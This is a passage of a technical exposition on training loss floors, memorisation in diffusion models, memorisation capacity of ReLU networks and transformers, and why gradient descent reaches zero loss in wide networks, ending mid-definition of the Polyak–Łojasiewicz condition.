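Repeated measurements do the same in regression. Suppose that an experimenter takes r readings at each setting of an instrument, with independent errors of variance v. The best prediction at each setting is the mean of its readings, and the expected floor for squared loss is

v(1 − 1/r).

With one reading per setting, the lowest possible training loss is zero, and a large enough network can fit every measurement error. With two readings per setting, the minimum is half the error variance, and with ten it is 90% of the variance. Taking more readings at the same settings raises this minimum but brings the best prediction closer to the true value.

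### Denoising objectives

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, are close to the limit of infinitely many readings. Training takes an image x₀ from the training set and adds standard Gaussian noise ε scaled by σ, giving x = x₀ + σε. The network is trained to predict x₀ from x and σ with squared loss. The noise is drawn anew each time, and the training loss is an average over all its possible values. Since Gaussian noise can take any value, any training image could have produced a given x, so the target is random given the input. The best output is the conditional mean, an average of the training images weighted by the probability that each one produced x. The lowest possible training loss is therefore the conditional variance of x₀ given x and σ, averaged over the inputs.

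Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, write this floor at a given noise level as

E‖x₀‖² − E‖E[x₀ | x]‖².

The floor depends on the data and the noise but not on the network. It is positive at every positive noise level unless all the training images are identical. If training reused one fixed noisy version of each image instead of drawing new noise, each input would almost surely have a single target and the floor would be zero.

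Two one-pixel images, with values −1 and +1, are enough to calculate the floor on the loss. If x is the noisy pixel and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the best prediction of the clean pixel is tanh(x/σ²), and the floor is one minus the average of tanh²(x/σ²). Some diffusion models predict the noise ε instead of the clean image, which divides the squared error by σ².

| Noise size σ | Floor, predicting the clean pixel | Floor, predicting the noise |
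|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

At σ = 0.25 the noisy values around −1 and +1 hardly overlap, so the best predictor almost always recovers the right pixel. At large σ the input contains almost no information about the pixel, so the first floor approaches 1, the variance of the data.

Xu and colleagues found the same shape when they estimated the floor for real images from CIFAR-10, FFHQ-64 (faces) and a reduced version of ImageNet. In all three, the floor was close to zero up to a critical noise level, then rose quickly and levelled off at the variance of the data. The critical level was lowest for CIFAR-10, whose images are the smallest and so overlap at lower noise. They also tested several common diffusion models, most of which had losses well above the floor at intermediate noise levels. For models with 120 million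 to 1.5 billion weights, the loss followed a power law in computing power more closely after they subtracted the floor.

The table's two columns also show why a raw denoising loss is hard to interpret. Changing the target or noise level changes the floor, the part of the loss that no model can reduce, even if the network is equally good. Raju and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Loss Floor of Denoising Score Matching* that the denoising loss is the sum of this floor and an ideal loss, which a perfect model brings to zero. Training losses from different noise ranges or weightings have different floors. In their example, the raw losses ranked the models wrongly, and subtracting the floor restored the right order.

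### When diffusion models memorise

*Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models* (2025) stresses that the denoising loss on a finite training set has a single minimiser, whereas many different networks can reach zero loss in classification. A classifier has to fit its outputs only at n points and may do almost anything elsewhere, but the noisy inputs of a diffusion model cover the whole space, which fixes the best output everywhere. Generating images with the minimiser reproduces the training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, describe a model that learns this minimiser as "achieving zero training loss", but even this model's loss equals the floor, which is above zero.

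In practice, training usually stops long before that. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks with about 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps whatever the size of the training set, but copying began only after about 300 steps per training image, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly ten million for 32,768. The delay remained proportional to the size of the set even when every step used all the images, so repetition of individual images does not explain it. The proposed explanation is that networks learn smooth functions first, and the exact minimiser is very irregular at low noise. Wider networks produced good images sooner and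 also began to copy sooner.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed the proportionality on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They took memorisation to begin at the step where the loss on test images starts to diverge from the training loss. They tested networks of 3 million to 201 million weights, and the larger ones began memorising earlier but produced better images at their best point before then. Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that practical diffusion models avoid copying because their training sets are large and training ends early. Their experiments are small, and they leave open whether all of the findings hold for larger models.

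Limited network size is a second reason. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, increased the number of training images for networks of three widths and found that the wider networks kept copying training images at larger data set sizes. Around the transition, the models also generated some images many times that matched no training image. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that as the data set grew, a fixed model's training loss rose significantly and it stopped memorising. The book attributes this to the size of the model relative to the data. Part of the rise may come from an increase in the floor itself, since a larger set of images overlaps more under the same noise.

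Diffusion models can memorise typical examples before rare ones. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,000 artificial strings built from a hierarchy of rules, some applied more often than others. The models reproduced strings made of common parts first and rare ones later, even when no string occurred twice. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues contrast this with classifiers, which memorise outliers and mislabeled examples after learning the general pattern. Both kinds of model learn common structure first, but a classifier can fit typical examples from the pattern alone and needs to memorise only the atypical ones, while a diffusion model near its loss floor copies typical examples too.

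## How many examples a network of a given size can fit

If identical inputs always have the same label, some function fits the whole training set, but a given network may be too small to represent it. The memorisation capacity of a network is the largest number of examples it can fit with arbitrary labels. In theory, this number can grow with the square of the number of weights, but trained networks often fit fewer examples than they have weights.

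### A construction with two parameters per example

One hidden layer of ReLU units, which turn a number u into max(u, 0), can fit any n distinct inputs. According to *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026), Zhang and colleagues, who ran the experiments with random labels, showed that 2n + d parameters are enough for inputs in d dimensions.

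Start by projecting the inputs onto a line. Choose a vector a for which the numbers z_i = a · x_i are all different. Almost any vector works, because two distinct inputs have the same projection only when a is perpendicular to their difference. Number the examples so that the z_i increase, and place one threshold just before each of them:

b_1 < z_1 < b_2 < z_2 < … < b_n < z_n.

The network has one hidden unit per threshold and computes

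f(x) = Σ_j c_j max(a · x − b_j, 0).

Unit j outputs zero on every example before the jth, so f(x_1) depends only on c_1, f(x_2) only on c_1 and c_2, and so on. The equations f(x_i) = y_i therefore form a triangular system with positive numbers on the diagonal, which has exactly one solution for any targets y_i. The network has 2n + d parameters, made up of n thresholds, n output weights and the d entries of the vector a.

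The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on a line and have targets +1, −1 and +1. No linear classifier fits them, because the input with target −1 lies between the other two. The vector a = (1, 0) projects them to 0, 1 and 2, and the thresholds can be −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

| Input | Projection | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
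| (2, 2) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 |

The first row gives 0.5c_1 = 1, so c_1 = 2. The second gives 3 + 0.5c_2 = −1, so c_2 = −8, and the third gives 5 − 12 + 0.5c_3 = 1, so c_3 = 16. The fit is exact and uses eight parameters. With K classes, we solve the same system once per logit, and each additional class adds n output weights.

The network needs only 2n + d parameters because all its hidden units share the vector a. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values each, that is 103,072 parameters. In an ordinary fully connected layer, every unit has its own d input weights, so the same function would take about 154 million parameters. Adding a preceding layer with a single unit that computes the projection avoids most of the extra parameters.

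### Packing many labels into one weight

A network needs at least n parameters to fit n examples whose targets can be any real numbers. Yang and Yang explain that varying P parameters moves the vector of n outputs within a set of dimension at most P, which cannot fill an n-dimensional cube of possible targets if P is smaller than n. Class labels are easier to fit, because n examples in K classes have only Kⁿ possible labelings. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that a deep ReLU network can fit n labeled examples with about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if the inputs are not too close together.

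The network stores a string of labels in the binary digits of one weight and reads them out through successive layers. The labels 1, 0, 1, 1, for example, form the binary fraction 0.1011, which is 0.6875 in decimal. Doubling it gives 1.375, whose whole part is the first label. Doubling the remainder, 0.375, gives 0.75, so the second label is 0. Doubling 0.75 gives 1.5, and doubling the remaining 0.5 gives 1, so the last two labels are both 1. A few ReLU units are enough for each step.

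The full construction has three stages. The first layers project the inputs onto a line and stretch it until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart, so each point has its own whole-number position. The next layers divide the sorted points into roughly √n groups of roughly √n points. For each group, they output two long integers, one containing the positions of its points and the other their labels. The last layers go through these integers entry by entry, compare each stored position with that of the current input, and output the label for the matching position.

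The network saves parameters by using the same reading layers for every group. With groups of m points, it needs about n/m parameters for storage and m for reading, ignoring logarithmic factors. The sum n/m + m is smallest at m = √n. The resulting network is 12 units wide and has on the order of √n layers.

The number of parameters can hardly be reduced further. The VC dimension of an architecture is the size of the largest set of inputs for which it can produce every two-class labeling. An architecture that can fit every labeling of every well-separated set of n inputs therefore has VC dimension at least n. For fixed inputs, the outputs of a ReLU network are polynomials in its P parameters as long as no unit switches on or off, and such polynomials can produce only a limited number of sign patterns. Goldberg and Jerrum used this kind of counting in 1995 to show that the VC dimension is at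 most of order P². Fitting n examples therefore takes at least on the order of √n parameters, and Vardi and colleagues come within a factor of √(log n) of this bound.

Shallow networks cannot fit n examples with so few parameters. A network of depth D with P parameters has VC dimension at most of order PD log P, so P must be at least of order n/(D log n). Vardi and colleagues match this bound up to logarithmic factors. They split the data into n/D² parts of D² points, build a narrow network of depth about D for each part that outputs zero on all the other parts, and add up the outputs.

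A network with so few weights must store each one very precisely. A fixed architecture with P weights of B bits each has at most 2^(PB) settings, and n examples have 2ⁿ possible two-class labelings, so PB must be at least n to fit them all. A network with √n weights therefore needs about √n bits per weight. For a million examples this is about 1,000 bits, whereas training normally uses 16 or 32. With 32-bit weights, fitting arbitrary two-class labels for a million examples requires at least 31,250 weights. Vardi and colleagues show that about n/B weights of B bits are enough, up to logarithmic factors, so the deep construction reduces the number of weights but hardly changes the total number of bits. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can find a fit with far fewer than n parameters.

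### The distance between inputs

The reading layers identify each input by its stored position, and positions need more digits when inputs lie closer together. If all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and the separation distance is δ, the positions range up to about n²√d/δ, so each takes on the order of log(n²√d/δ) bits. This number is small if δ shrinks like a power of 1/n, but if δ shrinks exponentially in n, each position needs on the order of n bits and the saving disappears.

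In *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Siegel (2024) proved that if δ is below e^(−cn) for a certain constant c, any ReLU network that can fit all two-class labelings of all such inputs has at least n/6 parameters. The proof places T equally spaced points on a line, with T exponentially larger than n, and requires the output to change sign within n/2 freely chosen pairs of neighbours. There are about T^(n/2) ways to choose the pairs. A single setting of the weights works only for choices in which every pair is among its own sign changes, and the network's width and depth limit how many sign changes it has. The number of sign patterns the network can produce must therefore also grow like T^(n/2), but P parameters can produce only about T^P, up to factors that matter less as T grows. For large enough T, P must be at least proportional to n. Siegel also notes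 that a number of parameters proportional to n is always enough, because the inputs can be projected onto a line, where a piecewise linear function can pass through any n values.

Yang and Yang cover the range between these cases and separate width from depth. For a fixed input dimension, their networks of width W and depth D can fit every δ-separated set when

W²D² log W is of order n(log(1/δ) + log K).

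If 1/δ and K grow no faster than a power of n, a product WD of about √n is sufficient to fit n examples, and necessary up to logarithmic factors. A fully connected network has about W²D parameters, which equals about n/D when WD is about √n. This count is proportional to n at fixed depth and to √n at fixed width.

Yang and Yang also prove that the number of parameters must be at least of the order of the smaller of n and log(1/δ) + √(n log K). This lower bound rises from about √n to n as the inputs move closer together. Between these extremes, their construction uses more parameters than the lower bound requires. For two classes and log(1/δ) = √n, a network of fixed width needs a depth of at least order √n, but their construction has a depth of order n^(3/4).

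Stored photographs are far from the exponentially close case. Any two different CIFAR-10 images differ in at least one of their 3,072 values, by at least one brightness step out of 255. When the images are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, the smallest distance δ between two different images is therefore at least 1/14,134. So log(1/δ) is at most 9.6, which is less than log n, or 10.8 for 50,000 images.

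### Transformers and limited precision

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, read a sequence of tokens (words or word pieces) and use attention layers to combine information from different positions. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato for transformers that predict one label per sequence. The theorem gives the same rate as for ReLU networks. About √n parameters are enough to fit n sequences, up to logarithmic factors, and on the order of √n are needed to fit every two-class labeling.

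This rate again depends on very precise weights. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, note that the precision in Kajitsuka and Sato's construction grows without bound. They prove that for transformers of fixed precision, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to n on some data sets. Ignoring factors that depend on sentence length and vocabulary, this rate is also sufficient whenever a fit exists. The rate is the same whether the transformer answers at once or first writes out intermediate steps.

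Their work also includes a case where no network size is enough. A transformer that has no information about token positions and answers immediately gives the same output for two sentences that consist of the same symbol repeated a different number of times. This is because attention takes weighted averages of vectors, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. If the two sentences have different labels, they are in effect one input with conflicting labels.

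### Effective model complexity

The capacity theorems concern the best possible weights. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples networks fit with ordinary training. They used Nakkiran and colleagues' effective model complexity, which is the size of the largest training set that a network fits perfectly when trained in a given way. To find it, they trained a network on a small sample and checked whether it classified every example correctly. If it did, they started again from new random weights with a larger, independently drawn sample, and continued until the network failed. After a failure, they tried three more random seeds. Accepting 98% training accuracy instead of 100% made no significant difference.

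A network may fail merely because training stopped too early, so they required three signs that a run had reached a minimum of the loss:

- The norm of the gradient over all examples had to fall below a threshold, which they set by hand for each type of network.
- The average loss had to stop decreasing for ten consecutive passes through the data.
- The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, could have no eigenvalue below −0.01. A clearly negative eigenvalue indicates a saddle point, from which the loss can still fall.

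These conditions rule out unfinished training runs, but a better minimum may still exist elsewhere. Effective model complexity therefore depends on both the network and its training, and can be much lower than memorisation capacity.

Most of the experiments used 20 million artificial photographs in ten classes, generated by a diffusion model, because standard data sets were too small to reach the larger networks' limits. With random labels, both fully connected and convolutional networks fitted significantly fewer images than with the original labels, and fewer than they had parameters. The number they fitted grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. With the original labels, only the convolutional networks could fit more images than they had parameters. Labels that follow a pattern take less capacity to fit, because a network that has learned the pattern already fits many of the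 examples.

Replacing the images with random noise raised the capacity of both convolutional and fully connected networks, perhaps because noise images lie far apart. Shuffling every image's pixels in the same way lowered the capacity of convolutional networks, which rely on neighbouring pixels, but not of fully connected ones.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, into fewer and fewer groups. With more classes, the original labels were harder to fit but random labels were easier. Storage alone cannot explain the result for random labels, since each one carries more information when there are more classes. Their explanation is that with few classes, random labeling puts many dissimilar images in the same class, which conflicts with the network's tendency to treat similar images alike.

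Convolutional networks fitted more examples per parameter than fully connected networks and vision transformers, even when the labels were random, so their advantage does not come only from recognising patterns. Adding layers raised capacity per parameter more than widening the existing ones, in line with the theory. Networks with ReLU units fitted more examples than those with smoother tanh units, although training reached minima with both.

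Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, fit larger data sets than networks trained with gradient descent on the full training set. Stochastic gradient descent did about as well as Shampoo, an optimiser that uses approximate curvature information. With random labels, both lost their advantage over the other optimisers, which suggests that the advantage came from finding patterns rather than storing more examples. Weight decay reduced capacity, and so did label smoothing, which replaces each label with a slightly blurred distribution over classes. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks minima around which the loss changes slowly, improved performance on new images without reducing capacity. The experiments covered only a few settings of each factor, so the rankings may not hold for other architectures or better-tuned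 training.

The interpolation threshold is the size at which a network can only just fit its training set. As networks grow, their error on new examples often falls, rises near this threshold, and falls again beyond it, a pattern known as double descent. In linear regression the threshold is where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, but in neural networks it depends on effective model complexity. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the size of the training set instead. Their transformers' test loss rose as the information in the data approached what the model could store, and fell rapidly once the data exceeded it. One explanation they offer is that a model with no room to store each example separately must share information between examples. Vardi and colleagues note that their construction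 would put the threshold at far fewer parameters than examples, if training could find such networks.

### Measuring capacity in bits

Example counts are hard to compare across tasks because a random label from K classes carries log₂ K bits, while a whole sequence carries many more. Measuring capacity in bits per parameter accounts for this difference. By Cover's count, a linear classifier with d weights can fit most random two-class labelings of slightly fewer than 2d points, or about 2 bits per weight. The 50,000 random labels that Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 contain 166,000 bits. Their networks had 1.2 to 1.7 million weights, so they needed to store only 0.10 to 0.14 bits per weight, which was well within their capacity.

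Morris and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured how much a model had memorised as the information content of the data minus the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model's predictions. As the training set grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of 25.1 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences.

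This capacity sets a lower limit on the training loss. If random data contain twice as many bits as the model can store, the average loss per token cannot fall below half of log 2,048, or 3.8 nats, even though every sequence is distinct. Text corpora also contain far more information than the models trained on them can store, but they have patterns that reduce how much a model needs to store.

Three other studies obtained different values. According to Basareh and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li trained several kinds of language model on artificial biographies. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used small two-layer transformers to study grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on new examples long after fitting the training set. They measured capacity on inputs that each had a single random label. Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on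 random facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, and required the model to predict every object correctly.

| Study | Data | Measure | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Artificial biographies | Information learned | about 1 after 100 exposures, about 2 after 1,000 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | Total information stored | 3.5 to 3.6 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per input | Total information stored | 0.79 |
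| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Every fact correct | 2.0 to 2.2 on the six largest sets |

Numerical precision explains little of the spread. When Morris and colleagues doubled it from 16 to 32 bits, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reduced the precision of a convolutional network's weights from 32 bits to 8 and used four times as many, which kept the total number of bits the same. The network could fit one random label from ten classes for every four weights, or 0.83 bits per 8-bit weight, so most of the bits in a trained weight do not store labels.

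### Exposures, tuning and task

How many examples a network can fit depends strongly on the number of exposures, meaning how often it sees each example. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate doubled between 100 and 1,000 exposures. In Song and Ye's experiments, the number of passes needed to reach 99% accuracy on random labels grew as 12.07 exp(11.1f), where f is the fraction of the model's estimated capacity that the data occupy. This is about 37 passes at one tenth of capacity and 3,100 at one half. They fitted the formula only up to f = 0.51, but it suggests that a fixed training budget can run out well before the network reaches capacity.

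Training for a fixed number of steps can underestimate capacity more on large data sets, because the model sees each example fewer times. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so a model saw each sequence 128,000 times in a set of 16,000 but only 256 times in a set of 8 million. On their two largest sets, a model with 8 million parameters ended training below its plateau, and they expected it to store more with further training. They regard all their capacity measurements as lower bounds, since gradient descent may miss better solutions.

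Tuning can change not only the estimate but also how it scales. For each number of facts, Basareh and colleagues searched for the smallest width at which training reached and held 100% accuracy. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures and ran 60 trials of the training settings for each of two learning-rate schedules. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly like n^0.75, and the number of weights outside the token embeddings like n^1.5. When they also tuned the weight decay and the way the learning rate declined, the width grew only logarithmically:

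width = 2.756 log(n + 80.6) − 10.09.

Statistical tests rejected a power law in favour of this formula, but only once the data included sets of 12,480 facts or more. The largest set had 49,920 facts, so it is uncertain whether the formula holds far beyond that.

Random batches also raised the width that these transformers seemed to need. An unlucky batch could make the loss spike, and training then took many steps to recover, so Basareh and colleagues computed each step from all the facts. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found an advantage for stochastic gradient descent, but only with labels that followed a pattern, so the two results are compatible.

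Depth helped less in these experiments than the theory allows. At a width of 8, the transformer could memorise at most 730 facts with one layer and 4,850 with sixteen, less than a sevenfold increase. The deeper networks used more of the training budget before they converged, and more of their runs reached full accuracy but did not maintain it. Longer training might therefore raise their capacity.

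The task affects the estimates as well. Morris and colleagues counted information from every token, even in sequences the model had only partly memorised, whereas a perfect fit allows no errors. Song and Ye used the same definition of stored information but asked for only one label per input, and found less than a quarter as many bits per parameter. The two studies also differed in architecture and training, so the task may not fully explain the gap. The transformers of Basareh and colleagues needed less width for facts that followed rules, such as a sibling relation that holds in both directions, than for random facts. This difference disappeared with the restricted tuning.

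### Embedding parameters

A logarithmic width is consistent with the finding that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, provided the count includes the embedding table, which stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Basareh and colleagues gave every entity its own token and used three relations, so the vocabulary grew in proportion to the number of facts.

| Facts | Smallest width | Share of parameters in the embedding table | Bits per parameter, all parameters |
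|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 2.18 |

At 49,920 facts, the embedding table had more than 300,000 parameters and the rest of the network had 4,617. The total parameter count therefore grew almost in proportion to the information in the data, as in the earlier studies.

In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and changed the vocabulary. With 9,216 entities and one relation, the network needed a width of only 6 and had about 55,800 parameters, almost all of them embeddings. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the embedding table was much smaller, but the required width rose to 45. This network had about 33,600 parameters, three quarters of them outside the table. Specifying the objects takes 121,000 bits for the first set of facts and 61,000 for the second, so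 the networks stored 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter. That is a difference of only about a fifth, even though the required width changed by a factor of 7.5.

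## Why gradient descent reaches zero loss in wide networks

The capacity theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. No known efficient method works for every network and data set. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) cites Blum and Rivest's result that the general training problem is NP-complete. Yet gradient descent from random weights usually succeeds, and since 2018 several groups have proved that it does so when the network is wide enough.

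### A loss surface that is not convex

A function is convex if the straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A convex loss has no bad local minima, so gradient descent with small steps cannot get stuck in one.

Even a network with two weights can have a loss that is not convex. Suppose a network has one linear hidden unit and outputs abx, where a and b are its weights, and is trained to output 1 at x = 1. Its loss ½(ab − 1)² is zero at (a, b) = (2, ½) and at (½, 2). Halfway between them, at (1.25, 1.25), the loss is about 0.16, but if it were convex it would be zero there. The loss is also positive between solutions that are closer together, because the solutions lie on the curve ab = 1 and the straight line between two nearby points on it leaves the curve.

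*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that the loss of an overparameterised network is typically not convex in any neighbourhood of a solution. With P parameters and n < P equations to satisfy, the solutions generally form a curved surface of dimension P − n. A network with too few parameters usually has isolated minima, and the loss is convex close to each of them. *Fit without fear* (2021) concludes that the analysis of overparameterised training cannot be based on convexity, even local convexity.

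If training changes only the output layer, squared loss is convex in that layer's weights, and its minimum is zero once the network is wide enough, as Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) note in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. The random features of a very wide network are already linearly separable, so the last layer alone can fit the training data. It is harder to explain what happens when gradient descent also changes the hidden layers.

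### How the errors shrink

Let u_i be the network's output on example i and r_i = u_i − y_i its residual, the difference from the target. Take the loss L = ½ Σ r_i², which is the mean squared error multiplied by n/2. With very small steps, the weights w follow

dw/dt = −∇L = −Σ_j r_j ∇u_j.

By the chain rule, output i changes at the rate ∇u_i · dw/dt, and therefore

dr/dt = −Hr, with H_ij = ∇u_i · ∇u_j.

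The matrix H is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry H_ij measures how much a step that corrects example j also changes the output on example i. A matrix of inner products has no negative eigenvalues. If its smallest eigenvalue stays at or above some λ > 0, then

d‖r‖²/dt = −2 r · Hr ≤ −2λ‖r‖²,

so ‖r‖² is at most e^(−2λt) times its initial value. The loss goes to zero exponentially fast, whatever the labels are.

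This derivation doesn't require convexity or a particular width. But H depends on the weights, which change during training, so the proof must show that H's smallest eigenvalue starts positive and stays positive.

### Why width keeps the kernel nearly constant

Widening the two-weight network to m linear hidden units gives the output f = (1/√m) Σ a_i b_i x. For the single example x = 1, the kernel is one number, H = (1/m) Σ (a_i² + b_i²). Gradient descent with very small steps gives df/dt = −Hr and dH/dt = −4fr/m, where r is the output minus the target, so H² − 4f²/m stays constant during training. Suppose H starts at 2 and the target is 1.

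| Hidden units m | Final H, starting from output 0 | Lowest H, starting from output −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 2.0001 | 1.9999 |

With one unit and a starting output of −1, the weights are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). They move towards (0, 0), where the gradient vanishes and the loss is still ½. With more units, each weight needs to change the output only a little, so the kernel hardly changes and the output passes through zero on its way to the target.

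Du and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a network with m hidden ReLU units and output (1/√m) Σ a_r max(w_r · x, 0). The entries of each w_r start as independent standard normal numbers, and each a_r is +1 or −1 at random. In the main theorem, the inputs have length 1 and gradient descent trains only the vectors w_r. The kernel entry H_ij is then x_i · x_j times the fraction of hidden units active on both inputs, so it changes only when units switch on or off.

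The proof supports itself in a circle. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel at infinite width. In a wide enough network, the random initial kernel is close to this limit. As long as the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the residuals shrink exponentially, and the total distance that any w_r travels is at most

√n ‖r(0)‖ / (√m λ₀).

If the weights w_r move at most a distance R, a unit can switch on input x_i only if w_r · x_i started within R of zero. Since w_r · x_i starts as a standard normal number, at most a fraction 0.8R of the units can switch. For large m, this fraction is too small to bring the eigenvalue down to λ₀/2. The eigenvalue therefore never reaches λ₀/2, because by the first moment it did, the weights could not have moved far enough to cause it.

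For a fixed probability of failure, the proof requires a width of order n⁶/λ₀⁴. Du and colleagues trained such networks on 1,000 random points with random real-valued targets. In line with the proof, wider networks converged faster, fewer of their units switched on or off, and their weights moved less.

### Why non-parallel inputs give a positive eigenvalue

At infinite width, the kernel entry for two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ is cos θ (π − θ)/2π. Each input x corresponds to a function of the weight vector w that equals x where w · x ≥ 0 and zero elsewhere. The kernel has a zero eigenvalue only if these functions are linearly dependent. Du and colleagues proved that they are linearly independent whenever no two inputs are parallel, so the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive.

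The function for x_i jumps where w crosses the hyperplane w · x_i = 0. If no other input is parallel to x_i, some points on this hyperplane lie on no other input's hyperplane. Near such a point, only the function for x_i jumps. The other functions cannot cancel this jump, so the coefficient of the function for x_i must be zero. The same argument applies to every input, so all the coefficients must be zero.

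A network without biases needs more than distinct inputs, because its output at 2x is always twice its output at x, which rules out most pairs of targets. Appending a constant 1 to every input fixes this by acting as a bias, since (x, 1) and (x′, 1) are parallel only if x = x′. Allen-Zhu and colleagues use inputs of this form, so they need only assume that the inputs are distinct. Two identical inputs have identical gradients and therefore produce two identical rows in H. The smallest eigenvalue of H is then zero and the proof fails. It has to fail in this case, because the two inputs may have different labels, and no network can fit both.

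Near-duplicate inputs make the width bound much larger. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 0.01 radians, λ₀ ≈ 0.0016, so the factor 1/λ₀⁴ in the bound is about 1.5 × 10¹¹.

### Why random labels take longer

The smallest eigenvalue guarantees a minimum speed, but many labelings allow much faster progress. Take two similar inputs with the kernel

H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

Apart from a factor of ½, this is the infinite-width ReLU kernel for two inputs at an angle of 13.4 degrees. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.9, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.1. If the outputs start at zero, the residuals shrink like e^(−1.9t) when the two labels are equal and like e^(−0.1t) when they are opposite.

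| t | Share of error left, equal labels | Share of error left, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.007% | 61% |
| 50 | about 10⁻³⁹% | 0.7% |

Gradient descent fits equal labels 19 times faster than opposite labels because a correction to one output also corrects the other. With opposite labels, each correction undoes most of the other. For targets 1 and 0, both outputs first approach the average target, 0.5, and separate later. At t = 2 they are 0.58 and 0.40.

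Larger steps cannot remove the difficulty, because training diverges if the step size exceeds 2/1.9. A step size of 1/1.9 fits equal labels in one step but needs about 85 steps to reduce the error on opposite labels to 1% of its initial value.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, extended this calculation to n examples. If the infinite-width kernel has eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors v_i of length 1, and the initial outputs are small, then after k steps of size η

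‖r‖² ≈ Σ (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_i · y)².

The speed of training depends on how much of the label vector y lies along each eigenvector. If the labels are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected value of (v_i · y)² is 1 for every i. Random labels therefore put as much weight, on average, on the slowest direction as on the fastest.

Arora and colleagues computed the kernel for two classes each of MNIST and CIFAR images. Its eigenvalues fell off quickly. The true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly across all the eigenvectors. Gradient descent reduced the loss faster on the true labels than on the random ones, and it was extremely slow on labels they constructed from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

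This explains why Zhang and colleagues observed slower training on random labels, at least for very wide two-layer networks with squared loss. With true labels, most of the loss is gone before the component along the slowest eigenvector matters. However, any small component along that eigenvector still decays at the slowest rate, so true labels do not necessarily bring the loss to exactly zero at a faster eventual rate.

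The same division determines how far the weights move. In the wide limit, the squared distance is y · H⁻¹y, which in the two-input example is 1.05 for equal labels and 20 for opposite ones. Arora and colleagues proved a bound on test error that grows with this quantity. In their experiments, the quantity and the test error both rose as they randomised more labels.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

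The kernel proof keeps H almost constant, which is more than convergence requires. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition asks only that the gradient be large wherever the loss is large. In the version that Liu and colleagues call PL*, a loss satisfies the condition on a region if, for some μ > 0,

‖∇L‖² ≥ μL

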